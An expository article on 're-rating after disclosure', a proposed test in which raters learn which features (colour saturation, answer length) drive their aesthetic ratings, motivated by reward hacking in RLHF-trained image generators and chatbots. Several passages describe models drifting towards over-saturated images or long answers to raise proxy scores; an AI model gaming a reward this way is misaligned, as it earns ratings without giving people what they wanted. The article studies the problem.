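# Re-rating after disclosure: testing whether people stand by what drives their aesthetic judgments

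## What the test asks and why it was proposed

Re-rating after disclosure tests whether people stand by what drives their aesthetic judgments. People rate a set of images, stories or chatbot answers. An analyst works out which features of the items predict the ratings and tells the raters, who then keep their ratings or change them. The test is of interest mainly because developers now train many AI systems on human ratings, and a high rating may not mean that people got what they wanted.

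Suppose a company wants its image generator to make better landscapes. It asks people to rate the generator's landscapes from 0 to 10, trains the generator on the ratings, and repeats the process with the new landscapes. Scores rise with each round, but so does colour saturation, making the grass greener and the skies bluer. This is aesthetic drift, a gradual change in the style of a system's output as training pushes it towards higher ratings. Nobody asked for more saturation, and the raters, if asked what they look for, would probably mention light, mood or a sense of space. The company may have found out what its raters like, or it may only have found a way to get high ratings from them.

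The company is imaginary, but real image generators can drift in the same way. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro to score well on HPS, a model that predicts which images people will prefer. The generator moved towards vibrant backgrounds and striking colours, and often ended up producing unrealistic, over-saturated pictures. According to *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), such predictors often put too much weight on bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people.

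### How a system learns from ratings

Training an image generator takes far more images than people could rate by hand, so developers collect human judgments and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the generator so that images with a high predicted score become more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same stages for chatbots.

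The judgments are often votes between two images rather than scores from 0 to 10. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links the votes to a score r for each image:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two images with equal scores split the vote evenly, and with a one-point lead, the higher-scoring image gets about 73% of the votes. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the actual votes as likely as possible. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, using about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models without knowing which model produced which.

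A vote of this sort records which image won but not why, so anything that tends to separate winners from losers, such as composition, subject or saturation, can affect r. A driver is any feature of the rated items that moves a person's ratings, whether or not the person knows about it. Its driver weight is the number of rating points added by a one standard deviation increase in the feature, with the other measured features held fixed. A superficial driver is one that most people would not offer as a reason for thinking a work good, such as saturation in a landscape or length in a chatbot answer.

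### Reward hacking without an answer key

Reward hacking means raising the score a system trains on without delivering what the developers meant the score to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) linked it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can track a goal well but stop tracking it once somebody optimises the measure hard. Ban and colleagues saw this happen with taste when they trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev directly on their reward model. The reward kept climbing while image quality levelled off and then fell.

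Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. The true reward captures what one wants, and the proxy reward is what the system optimises. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is "unhackable" if increasing it can never decrease the true reward, and Skalse and colleagues proved that this is almost never the case. If all possible behaviour is allowed, including randomised behaviour, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning that it stays the same whatever the system does.

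The definition works well wherever someone can look up the true reward, as in mathematics, where there is a right answer. Some failures in image generation are nearly as easy to check, and recognizing them doesn't require a theory of beauty. Hong and colleagues found duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with the head of a bear. They assembled 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such a defect. HPS gave the image without the defect the higher score in 108 of the pairs, barely better than chance. Another widely used aesthetic predictor did so in 84. *AutoRubric-T2I* describes a case in which the prompt asked only for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The trained generator added a person, and the picture still scored high.

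The saturated landscapes are different, because the user asked for a landscape and got one. If a rater gives a lurid image of a valley a 9, there is no correct answer to check that rating against.

Researchers have other grounds for calling something a hack, but each is hard to apply to taste. One is a drop in other scores. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports reward hacking when images optimised for an aesthetic score did steadily worse on ImageReward and HPSv2. But those two scores are also predictions of what people like, and HPSv2 is the scorer that led to Janus-Pro's over-saturated pictures. Disagreement between predictors of taste does not alone show which is closer to anyone's taste.

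One can also compare the trained generator with its untrained version. Ban and colleagues did this because their generator drifted towards photorealism, and they note that a single image often doesn't show whether it is too photorealistic. An automated judge therefore compared each new image with one the untrained generator had made from the same prompt. This comparison can show that the style changed but not that the change was bad, and Ban and colleagues used it only where photorealism conflicted with the request, as when the user had asked for a cartoon. A request for "a mountain valley at dawn", by contrast, doesn't specify how much colour the image should have.

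Fresh votes can show what people prefer. Ban and colleagues put their finished version of FLUX.2-dev, which they had trained with extra safeguards, on the Arena leaderboard, where it scored 69 points above the version they had started from. That is good evidence that users prefer it. But fresh votes on the landscapes would not settle the dispute, because they would come from people with the same weakness for colour, and the dispute is about how much those people's votes are worth.

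Collecting more votes doesn't help either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that many different reward functions fit the same preference data, however much of it there is, so a feature with no bearing on quality can be indistinguishable from one that matters. People who run these systems meet this problem in practice. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, acknowledges that the effect of answer style is hard to separate from genuine user preference. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) offers a method for removing the influence of length from reward models, but leaves open whether people's preferences are independent of length, since a thorough answer tends to be long.

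Developers can decide which drivers should count without asking people. While training their reward model, Ban and colleagues randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images to make its scores less sensitive to those properties. This is reasonable engineering, but it means deciding in advance that saturation should count for little. Removing a driver can also have side effects. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length in training a small language model, the answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Before risking such effects, a developer would want to know whether people object to the driver.

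### Asking the raters

The proposal is to put the question to the people who gave the ratings. Tell them that saturation predicts their scores, show them the landscapes again, and let them re-rate. In order:

1. People rate the landscapes, knowing nothing of the analysis to come.
2. An analyst measures features of the images, saturation among them, and estimates the weight of each in the ratings.
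3. The analyst tells the raters which features predict their ratings. This is the disclosure.
4. The raters say whether saturation is an acceptable basis for their ratings (endorsement) or should not have affected them (disowning), and they rate the same images again.
5. The analyst measures the revision, meaning the change in the ratings or in the driver weight between the two rounds. Some change appears whenever people rate the same items twice and hear nothing in between. This retest noise is the baseline.
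6. The analyst looks for other causes of the revision, for instance by giving a control group a false disclosure, which names a feature that does not in fact drive their ratings.
7. The analyst decides what the endorsements, disownings and revisions imply about the system.

If a rater learns about the saturation, says colour should not have counted for so much, and lowers her scores for the heavily saturated valleys, that counts towards exploitation, because the generator was earning its scores through something she rejects. If she says she has always liked vivid landscapes and keeps her scores the same, that counts towards satisfaction. A rater can also reject saturation as a reason but give the same scores again, and mixed outcomes like this need separate rules.

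The idea is attractive because it adds a kind of evidence that votes don't contain. The images stay the same and only the rater's knowledge changes. Ghafouri and colleagues list some marks of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, it holds when the question is reworded, it predicts what the person does, and it fits with the person's related attitudes. They worry that many ratings would fail such checks because people had no settled view to report. In one of their analyses, dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The re-rating test in effect adds another mark, that a genuine preference persists after the person learns what drives it.

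The test gives the second rating more authority than the first, so it makes sense only if informed judgment deserves at least some extra weight. One could object that an unprompted response to a landscape is the best evidence of taste, and that a person who has just learned about colour statistics is no longer simply looking at the picture.

### Three reasons for doubt

Even someone who accepts this has to worry about compliance. "Your scores depend on saturation" can easily sound like a reproach, and a rater who hears it that way may lower her scores for the vivid images because she thinks the researcher wants her to. Psychologists call this a demand effect, a change in responses caused by what participants think the experimenter wants or expects. The rater would seem to have disowned the influence of saturation and revised her judgment, even though her opinion of the pictures had not changed.

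A different worry is that the revision is sincere but the disclosure caused it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on research in psychology and economics to argue that people often build their preferences while answering, so asking about a preference already influences it. A rater might have genuinely enjoyed the blue skies until someone pointed out how blue they were. Her new scores would then reflect a new taste, and it would be wrong to conclude from them that the generator had misled her before.

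Raters who learn that saturation drives their scores may endorse its influence, even though hardly anyone would have named it beforehand as a reason for calling a landscape good. They may have learnt something true about their own taste, or they may be making the best of an awkward discovery, and it isn't obvious that a developer should treat both cases the same way.

### How direct the evidence is

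No published study appears to have run the full sequence on aesthetic ratings. The closest is *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), in which 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. In some conditions, participants saw after each choice what a statistical model would infer from it, for example that they love emotional depth, and could affirm or correct the inference. This is close to disclosure followed by endorsement or disowning, but participants did not revisit their choices, so the experiment does not measure revision. The film study also shows that people can endorse a description of their taste that predicts their choices no better than one they like less. When participants could only affirm or remove inferences, they preferred profiles that used this feedback to profiles based on their choices alone, but the feedback did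 not improve predictions of their choices.

Most of the other evidence concerns single steps. Several studies of what drives aesthetic judgments suggest that the landscape example may exaggerate how much colour affects people's own ratings. *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025) describes colour, contrast and saturation as modest predictors of aesthetic preference. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), liking an image's content and being willing to share it influenced average ratings more than composition, light or colour did. Even as a modest driver, saturation could still produce a lot of drift if it is easier for a generator to change than whatever makes a scene moving.

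Whether people know what drives their judgments is a separate question, and much of the research on it is outside aesthetics. One study within aesthetics, *Deconstructing Taste* (2026), compared the features people named with measured visual features in judgments of car wheel style. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) made a similar comparison for moral decisions. The largest dataset is from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, in which Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 chatbot answers. They found that length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey of people's priorities did not cover, tracked the ratings at least as closely as text measures of the qualities it did cover.

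In other studies, people rate an equation or a painting, learn something, and rate it again. Raters in *Judgments of mathematical beauty are resistant to revision through external opinion* revised their view of an equation in 21% of cases after seeing an outside opinion. In *Reappraising Abstract Paintings after Exposure to Background Information*, the average rating rose from 5.11 to 6.17 as participants learnt the artist, the title, the artist's and a critic's comments, and a recent bid. *Cognitive and affective reflection increases appreciation for less preferred subcategories* had people rate paintings before and after training in appreciation. Participants in these experiments learnt about the work, other people's opinions of it, or how to look at paintings, but not what had been driving their own ratings.

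## Finding what drives the ratings and what raters already know about it

An analyst has to identify what drives people's ratings before disclosing it to them. The standard method is called policy capturing or judgment analysis. One person judges many cases, the analyst measures features of each case, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce the judgments. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) traces the method to a 1955 article by the psychologist Kenneth Hammond on how clinical psychologists reach their judgments.

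### Estimating the weights

For a single rater and a pile of landscapes, the simplest formula is:

rating of image j = a + w₁x₁ⱼ + w₂x₂ⱼ + … + eⱼ

Here x₁ⱼ might be the saturation of image j and x₂ⱼ its brightness, each in standard deviations above or below the average image. The driver weights are w₁ and w₂, a is the rater's score for an average image, and eⱼ is the part of her rating that the features don't explain. If w₁ is 0.8, one extra standard deviation of saturation adds 0.8 points to her rating.

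The regression can mislead when the images come from different prompts. Suppose half the images show alpine lakes and half show car parks. The lakes are more colourful, and a rater likes lakes. The regression will attribute her liking for lakes to saturation, even if she never prefers the more colourful of two lakes. Adding a fixed effect, a separate baseline for each prompt, prevents this because the weights then depend only on comparisons between images from the same prompt.

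Chen and colleagues used a fuller version of this formula in their analysis of PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In PRISM, up to four chatbots answered the same opening message, and the person who had written it rated each answer from 1 to 100. The formula is:

s_icj = α_c + Σ_k β_k x_cjk + μ_m(j) + π_p(j) + ε_icj

Here s_icj is the rating person i gave to answer j in conversation c. The fixed effect α_c absorbs everything the answers in a conversation have in common, including the request and how generously the person tends to rate. Each x_cjk is the amount of feature k in the answer, and β_k is the weight of that feature. The term μ_m(j) adjusts for which chatbot wrote the answer. Without it, the weight on length would include the effect of other good qualities of chatbots that tend to write long answers. The term π_p(j) adjusts for the answer's position on the screen, and ε_icj is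 the remainder.

A one standard deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, the largest weight of the twelve features Chen and colleagues measured. Relevance to the prompt was second, at 3.69 points. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, and the language of refusals and disclaimers with ratings 2.14 points lower. Words of caution made almost no difference. Together, the twelve features explained only a modest part of the ratings. Which chatbot wrote the answer and where it appeared accounted for 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding the features raised this to 25.6%.

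Doherty and colleagues treat the unexplained part of a person's judgments as inconsistency, and say they usually find a lot of it. In one study they describe, 16 insurance managers judged 200 job candidates. When checked on other cases, the managers' estimated policies correlated with their judgments at between 0.45 and 0.70, so the policies accounted for between a fifth and a half of the variation. With landscapes, the remainder might also come from features that nobody measured, such as a resemblance to the place where the rater grew up. Showing the rater some images twice helps to distinguish such features from inconsistency. If she gives an image the same unexplained 9 both times, something about the image is probably the reason.

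### How many ratings each person must give

The PRISM weights are averages over all participants, but each disclosure goes to one person, and individual weights vary considerably. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their scores, Chen and colleagues estimate an average length weight of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the individual weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven gives length no credit or counts it against an answer. The disclosure "You rate long answers higher" would be false for those people.

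How precisely an analyst can estimate one person's weight depends mainly on the number of ratings. The standard error, which is the typical size of the mistake in the estimate, is roughly:

standard error = σ / √(n(1 − R²))

In this formula, σ is the typical size of the unexplained remainder, n is the number of ratings, and R² is the share of the feature's variation that the other measured features predict. Suppose that σ is 2 points on the 0 to 10 scale and that saturation is unrelated to the other features. With 21 ratings, the standard error is 0.44 points, so a real weight of 0.5 would be hard to tell from zero. With 160 ratings, it falls to 0.16, and the same weight would be easy to tell from zero. If brightness and contrast together predict half of the variation in saturation, the rater has to score twice as many images for the same precision.

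No fixed number of ratings is enough in every case, but 100 to 200 per person seems a reasonable target for a handful of features and a driver of moderate size. PRISM has about 21 per person. When Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.021. The correlations were similarly low in their simulations, even when the simulated people had stable differences of the size found in the data. So people probably differ in lasting ways, but 21 ratings are too few to tell how any particular person differs.

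Participants in the older studies had to do much more. Doherty and colleagues describe one in which accounting students judged 160 job offers, each with 19 attributes. Rating 160 landscapes at ten seconds each would take about half an hour, but 160 short stories at five minutes each would take more than 13 hours.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, had this problem with fiction. They combined five datasets containing 1,471 stories and 101 readers, many of whom had rated only a few stories. To get more training examples, they paired the stories each reader had scored and trained a model to predict which story in each pair that reader preferred. Twenty stories make 190 pairs, but all of those pairs are still based on the reader's ratings of only 20 stories.

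The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and predicted the readers' preferences better than a simple weighted sum did. Its disadvantage is that a feature's importance score measures how much the feature helps to predict the preference, not whether the reader wants more or less of it. A reader who learns that sentence length matters to her ratings would surely ask whether she prefers longer or shorter sentences. The analyst could answer by checking how the predictions change as sentences get longer.

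Marco and colleagues grouped readers by these importance scores and found two broad profiles. The first group, mostly lay readers, put more weight on readability and rich language. The second, mostly experts, cared more about how themes develop, how varied the rhetoric is and how feeling changes through the story. If a reader's personal estimate is too noisy, an analyst could describe their group's profile instead, as long as the analyst makes clear that it may not fit them individually.

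### Choosing which features to measure

A regression can only give weight to features that researchers have measured, and they usually choose those features by hand. Marco and colleagues chose 17 features of stories, including average sentence length, variety of vocabulary, swings in emotion and how predictable the text was to a language model. They left out features that overlapped too much with others, because a regression has trouble separating the effects of two features that nearly always occur together. They acknowledge that the list omits features like narrative framing and references to other books, which a critic might consider most important.

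Language models could be another source of candidate drivers. *What is Good?* (2026) extracts a theory of literary quality from a language model's reasoning about 30 texts, which range from the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* to anonymous forum posts. An analyst would still have to test whether the model's criteria also drive human ratings, and a feature that separates Morrison from a forum post may not help separate two competent short stories.

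With either method, the analyst should find candidate features in one batch of ratings and test them in another. Someone who tries 100 irrelevant features can expect about five to pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. Telling a rater that one of those drives their ratings would be an accidental false disclosure.

Raters' reasons can point to features that the researchers missed. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people when they would want an AI system to draft an email, and used a language model to sort their explanations into themes. In the final survey, 28% of the responses mentioned whether the necessary information was available, which was not one of the four factors the researchers set out to study.

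Raters' stated reasons are unlikely to reveal a driver that the raters don't know about, and they may add little information beyond the ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected a written justification with each preference between two chatbot answers. They trained a reward model to write such justifications before naming the better answer, and it scored 88.1 on a standard benchmark. The same kind of model scored 90.0 when trained only to name the better answer, and their best model trained on scores reached 94.1. This is weak evidence about the raters, since writing good justifications is hard for a model to learn, but it gives no reason to prefer explanations to ratings for finding drivers.

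Some influences on ratings lie outside the item, such as what raters believe about its origin. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compares human and machine translations of 15 recent novels. Readers couldn't reliably tell which was which, but they often preferred the version they believed to be human. Measuring the text would not detect this preference, so an analyst has to ask readers what they think they are reading or vary what they are told.

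### A predictor may not be a cause

A weight of 0.8 on saturation means that the rater gives saturated landscapes higher scores, but saturation may not be the reason. The generator may produce its strongest colours in sunsets, and she may like sunsets. The regression can control only for features that were measured.

Thorough answers tend to be long, so a rater who is told that length drives her scores and tries to correct for it may end up penalizing thoroughness. The analyst would record a revision, but the rater's new scores would be worse by her own standards.

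To find out whether a feature affects a rater's scores, the analyst has to change that feature and keep everything else the same. This is easy with saturation. The analyst makes one copy of a landscape with stronger colours and another with weaker ones, then scatters the copies among other images so that the rater doesn't see them side by side. The composition, subject and time of day are the same in every copy, so if her scores rise and fall with the saturation, then saturation is affecting them.

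Changing the length of a text without changing its content is much harder. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attempted something close to this with legal work. They had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks at three quality levels, labelled excellent, good and intermediate, by telling it how much depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance to aim for. Practising lawyers compared the answers in pairs and preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. However, the higher-level answer was nearly always longer, so always picking the longer answer would have selected the higher level in 99.3% of the pairs.

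So Yang and colleagues reversed the difference in length. They kept each excellent answer and generated a new version of the weaker answer, aiming to make it longer than the excellent one by as much as the original had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 600, the target was 1,400. Twelve of the lawyers who had judged the original pairs then judged 300 of the altered pairs. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The fall was larger against intermediate answers (from 74.4% to 42.8%) than against good ones (from 64.2% to 45.0%).

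To estimate how much of the original advantage went with length, they used a simple model:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

L is the part of the advantage associated with being longer, and Q is everything else that favours the excellent answer. Solving the two equations gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so about 66% of the original advantage was associated with length. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%.

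Yang and colleagues warn against concluding that the lawyers were biased towards long answers. Longer answers may contain more useful analysis, and writing to a word target may change an answer's quality in other ways. The model assumes that Q stays the same when the rival gets longer, but an intermediate answer that grows from 600 words to 1,400 may have become better, in which case the lawyers were right to change their minds.

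All 300 pairs contained a new answer, so we don't know how often these lawyers would have changed their verdicts on unaltered pairs. Such inconsistency would tend to pull the win rate towards 50%, but would not by itself take it down to 43.7%. In the original comparisons, the size of the length gap made no clear difference. Lawyers preferred the higher-level answer in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% of those with the largest. Yang and colleagues consider this compatible with judges who respond more to which answer is longer than to how much longer it is. That counts slightly against the idea that the lawyers were rewarding the extra content, though it doesn't rule it out.

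A cleaner test would edit answers in two ways, padding them with repetition to add words but no content, and condensing them to remove words but keep the content. If raters score the padded versions higher and the condensed versions lower than the originals, length itself is affecting their judgments. Until someone has run this test on the items in question, an honest disclosure would tell raters that they tend to score longer answers higher, without saying whether length is the reason.

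### What people can report about their own judgments

Once the analyst has a set of drivers, they need to find out whether the raters already know about them. Psychologists use the term self-insight for the match between the weights people report and the weights estimated from their judgments. Chen and colleagues cite research going back to Slovic and Lichtenstein in 1971 that found a partial match.

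The most famous explanation, from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), is that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked why they liked something, they rely on a theory of what would plausibly make someone like it. Their answers are right when that theory happens to be right, which is most likely when the real influence is noticeable and seems like a sensible cause. People should therefore be worst at reporting superficial drivers such as saturation, which probably isn't part of a rater's theory of what makes a landscape good.

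Much of the evidence came from experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their reports about themselves did not. In one, people with a fear of snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. They were actually hearing a fake recording that stayed steady during the snake slides. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group who knew the sounds were not their heartbeats, but when asked, they did not report being less frightened.

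In another experiment, participants wrote an essay against their own view, and those who felt they had freely chosen to write it shifted towards the position they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, before the essay, these participants gave their new opinion as their old one. A rater who has revised her view of a landscape may also believe she always felt that way, so the analyst has to compare the two sets of scores rather than rely on asking her whether she changed them.

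Some researchers were less pessimistic. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes Nisbett and Wilson's conclusions beside those of Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports could be "a rich source of data" when combined with other kinds. Research on policy capturing also suggests that people know more about their judgments than they can put into words. Doherty and colleagues report that 11 of the 40 students who had judged the 160 job offers agreed to come back. Each looked at a table of all 40 students' estimated weights, without names, and seven picked out their own. If they had guessed at random, each with a one in 40 chance of being right, the probability of seven or more correct picks would have been about two in a billion. Reilly and Doherty reported a similar result in 1992.

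Doherty and colleagues compare this to recognising one's own face. Almost anyone can find their face among photographs, but few people could describe it accurately in words and numbers. Stating weights is likewise much harder than recognising them. In another of their studies, university staff assigned salaries to fictional colleagues, and 40 of them also stated how much weight they gave to each consideration. For all 40, the weights estimated from their decisions predicted their other decisions better than their stated weights did.

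The recognition result is impressive, but the students had seen all 19 attributes of every job written out, whereas people rating a landscape see the picture without a list of attributes such as saturation. The 11 students who came back may also have been more interested in their own judgments than the 29 who didn't.

The email study by Lai and colleagues shows that people can be wrong about what drives their choices even when the factors are in plain view. The researchers wrote 16 scenarios covering every combination of four factors: the email's urgency, the effort needed to compose it, the sender's importance, and whether the email was routine or novel. Urgent emails therefore took no more effort on average than others, so the researchers could separate the effects of urgency and effort. Each participant made 15 choices between two scenarios. Across scenarios, effort correlated with the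 choices at 0.597 and urgency at about zero. Yet urgency came first when participants ranked the four factors.

Lai and colleagues overstate this a little when they call it a complete inversion. Participants did know that effort mattered, since they gave it an average rank of 2.18, close behind urgency at 2.06. A zero correlation also doesn't prove that urgency influenced no one. Participants seemed keener on help with urgent, routine emails than with urgent, novel ones, and opposite effects like these could cancel out in the average, although this pattern was not statistically significant. Still, the stated rankings were a poor guide. Predictions based on them were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for weighting all four factors equally and 61.3% for weights based on the choices themselves.

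People can also infer their own preferences from the wrong evidence. Eastwick, Smith and Ledgerwood (2019), in *How do people translate their experiences into abstract attribute preferences?*, gave participants 24 imaginary dates with partners who had more or less of an invented trait called Melb. Each date won or lost them points. When Melb was the only trait, how much participants said they valued it closely matched how well it had predicted the points. Their answers were less accurate when the partners also had a second trait. Participants also said they valued Melb more when the partners had more of it on average, whether or not it had helped them win points.

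Something similar could happen as an image generator drifts. If every landscape becomes more saturated, raters may conclude that they like saturated landscapes partly because they have seen so many. Eastwick and colleagues also summarise the correlation between the traits people say they value in others and the traits that predict whom they like. It is about 0.20 when people judge photographs and descriptions, and below 0.05 when they meet face to face. Rating landscapes on a screen is closer to judging photographs, which is mildly encouraging.

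### Other explanations for a mismatch

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung and colleagues, 2025), the one large study of stated reading preferences that Chen and colleagues discuss, had 60 readers each describe what they like to read and then choose between the texts in 100 pairs of creative texts. The match was again poor, with the descriptions of limited use for modelling the choices. A gap between stated and estimated weights can have causes other than readers not knowing their own taste.

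Noise is probably the most common of these explanations. If weights estimated from 21 ratings are as unstable as those in PRISM, even people who knew their true weights perfectly would appear to have very little self-insight. By the usual formulas for test reliability, the correlation between their reported weights and the estimated ones would be only about 0.2. An analyst who finds a low correlation should check how reproducible the estimated weights are before concluding that the raters lack self-insight.

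The analyst may also have measured the wrong thing. Before their conversations, the people in PRISM rated how important it was to them that a chatbot be factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on. Chen and colleagues tested whether those who stressed a quality gave more weight to a text measure of it. On average across seven qualities, they did not. But the text measures were crude. The one for factual and informative answers counted numbers and capitalised words, although people who care about facts have no particular reason to favour capitalised words. It was almost unrelated to how factual people found the answers.

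Chen and colleagues then replaced the text measures with other people's impressions, using the average rating that other participants had given each chatbot on each quality. People who placed more importance on a quality gave higher scores to chatbots that others had rated highly on it. Placing one standard deviation more importance on a quality was associated with an extra 0.93 rating points for a chatbot one standard deviation better on it, compared with 0.08 for the text measures. The average effect disappeared when they deliberately mismatched the qualities, for example by pairing the importance of safety with a reputation for creativity.

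So people's stated priorities were somewhat informative about their ratings, though only at the level of the qualities they perceived. The effect is small beside the 5.56 points for length. Part of the contrast may be technical, because a chatbot's reputation averages many people's impressions and is therefore a steadier measure than the word count of a single answer. The reputations for different qualities were also very similar, so it's hard to tell which quality people were responding to.

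In PRISM, people tended to perceive longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. Judgment researchers would say that people infer qualities they can't see directly from cues that they can. A rater who says she rewards informative answers, and whose scores rise with length, may be describing her judgment accurately while using length to judge how informative an answer is. She may not realise that she is using this cue or that it can mislead her, so a disclosure about length could tell her something new without contradicting her explanation.

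People also knew more about their length preferences than the survey suggested, because it hadn't asked about length. Participants could comment after each conversation, and 24% asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, while 7% asked for shorter ones. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and the link held when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations. The relative importance people gave the seven broad qualities did not predict their length weight.

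The comments are limited evidence of settled taste, because the automatic coding missed most of the indirect requests and someone may ask for brevity only because a chatbot has just rambled. But the result suggests that the wording of the question matters, since people who can't say how much they value concision in general may know quite well that they want shorter answers.

Finally, the weights may change with the situation. In PRISM, length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. A rater might want strong colour in a tropical beach scene and dislike it in a winter fog. If she reports that saturation doesn't matter to her, she may be right on average, and the estimated weight would depend on how many beach scenes the analyst happened to include.

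### Asking raters before telling them

How to interpret a re-rating depends on what the rater already knew. Suppose saturation has a weight of 0.8 for two raters, and both keep their scores after the disclosure. One had written beforehand that she loves vivid colour. She learnt nothing from the disclosure, so her unchanged scores don't show that her preference survives learning about its cause. It is useful to know that she already accepted saturation as a reason, but a survey could have established that without a second round of ratings. The other rater had mentioned only light, mood and a sense of space. He learnt something new from the disclosure, so his decision to keep his scores is the kind of evidence the test is meant to produce.

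The analyst can distinguish these two only by collecting their accounts before the disclosure. The best time is probably just after the first round of ratings, since asking about colour earlier could make people pay attention to it while they rate. An open question should come first, because a list of features suggests answers. Concrete questions can follow, such as whether the rater tends to give vivid images higher scores. These should cover several features, including some that don't affect the ratings, so that they don't reveal which ones do. A recognition task like the one in the job study could come last, in which the rater tries to pick out her own weights from other people's. If she succeeds, she knew something about what drives her ratings that she hadn't managed to put into words, and the disclosure will surprise her less than her written answer suggested.

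A rater who cites mood and light may still be responding to saturation, because saturated landscapes may be the ones people find atmospheric, just as the people in PRISM found long answers more factual. The analyst can check by asking a separate group to rate the images for atmosphere. If the more saturated images score higher, the disclosure should mention both saturation and atmosphere, so that the rater can consider whether saturation is how she recognises atmosphere or whether it has been raising her scores on its own.

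Explaining their ratings before the disclosure may itself affect how people re-rate. A rater who has just written that she looks for light and mood might be embarrassed to learn that saturation drives her ratings, and might lower her scores to stay consistent with what she wrote. To test for this, the analyst can have a random subset of raters skip the questions and go straight from the first ratings to the disclosure.

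## Telling raters what drives them and whether they can act on it

After the raters have explained their scores in their own words, the analyst tells them what the regression found. A sentence such as "Saturation predicts your ratings" may not be enough, because a rater has to believe that it applies to her and, if she dislikes what she learns, know how to score differently. Research on people who learn about influences on their judgment suggests that both are difficult.

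### What the disclosure should contain

The analyst can tell a rater either her own weights or the average weights of all participants. The averages are more precise but easy to dismiss. A rater who hears that people score vivid landscapes higher may well agree but assume, perhaps correctly, that she is an exception. If each person has scored enough images, the analyst should disclose individual weights.

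With fewer ratings, the analyst can combine the two. A standard way is to average the rater's own estimate with the group's, giving her own estimate more say the more precise it is:

combined weight = k × own estimate + (1 − k) × group average

k = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true weights across raters, and SE is the standard error of this rater's estimate. Suppose the group average is 0.5, τ is 0.4 and her own estimate is 0.8. After 160 ratings, with a standard error of 0.16, k is 0.86 and the combined weight is 0.76, close to her own estimate. After 21 ratings, with a standard error of 0.44, k falls to 0.45 and the combined weight to 0.64. The group average then gets more than half of the weighting, and the disclosure should include that fact.

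A weight of 0.8 means little to someone who has never run a regression, and a comparison is easier to follow. If a muted landscape is one standard deviation below the average saturation and a vivid one is one standard deviation above it, the weight implies a 1.6-point gap between their scores. A chart of the rater's scores against saturation would also show her the exceptions, such as a grey winter scene she gave a 9, and make clear that her preference for saturated images is only a tendency.

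The analyst can show a rater what saturation looks like by displaying two versions of one landscape that differ only in saturation. A sentence or a chart can't show this. But the vivid version may look garish beside the muted one, even if the rater would have enjoyed it on its own. So the pair should only illustrate the term, and it should use a landscape that she won't re-rate. For chatbot answers, the pair would be a padded and a condensed version of the same answer.

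The rater also needs to know how uncertain the estimate is, because if she wants to correct her scores, she has to know roughly how much to take off. With a standard error of 0.16, the 95% interval for the weight runs from about 0.5 to 1.1, so the gap between a muted and a vivid landscape could be from 1.0 to 2.2 points. She should also learn whether the analyst has shown, by having her rate edited copies, that saturation affects her scores, or only that the two are correlated.

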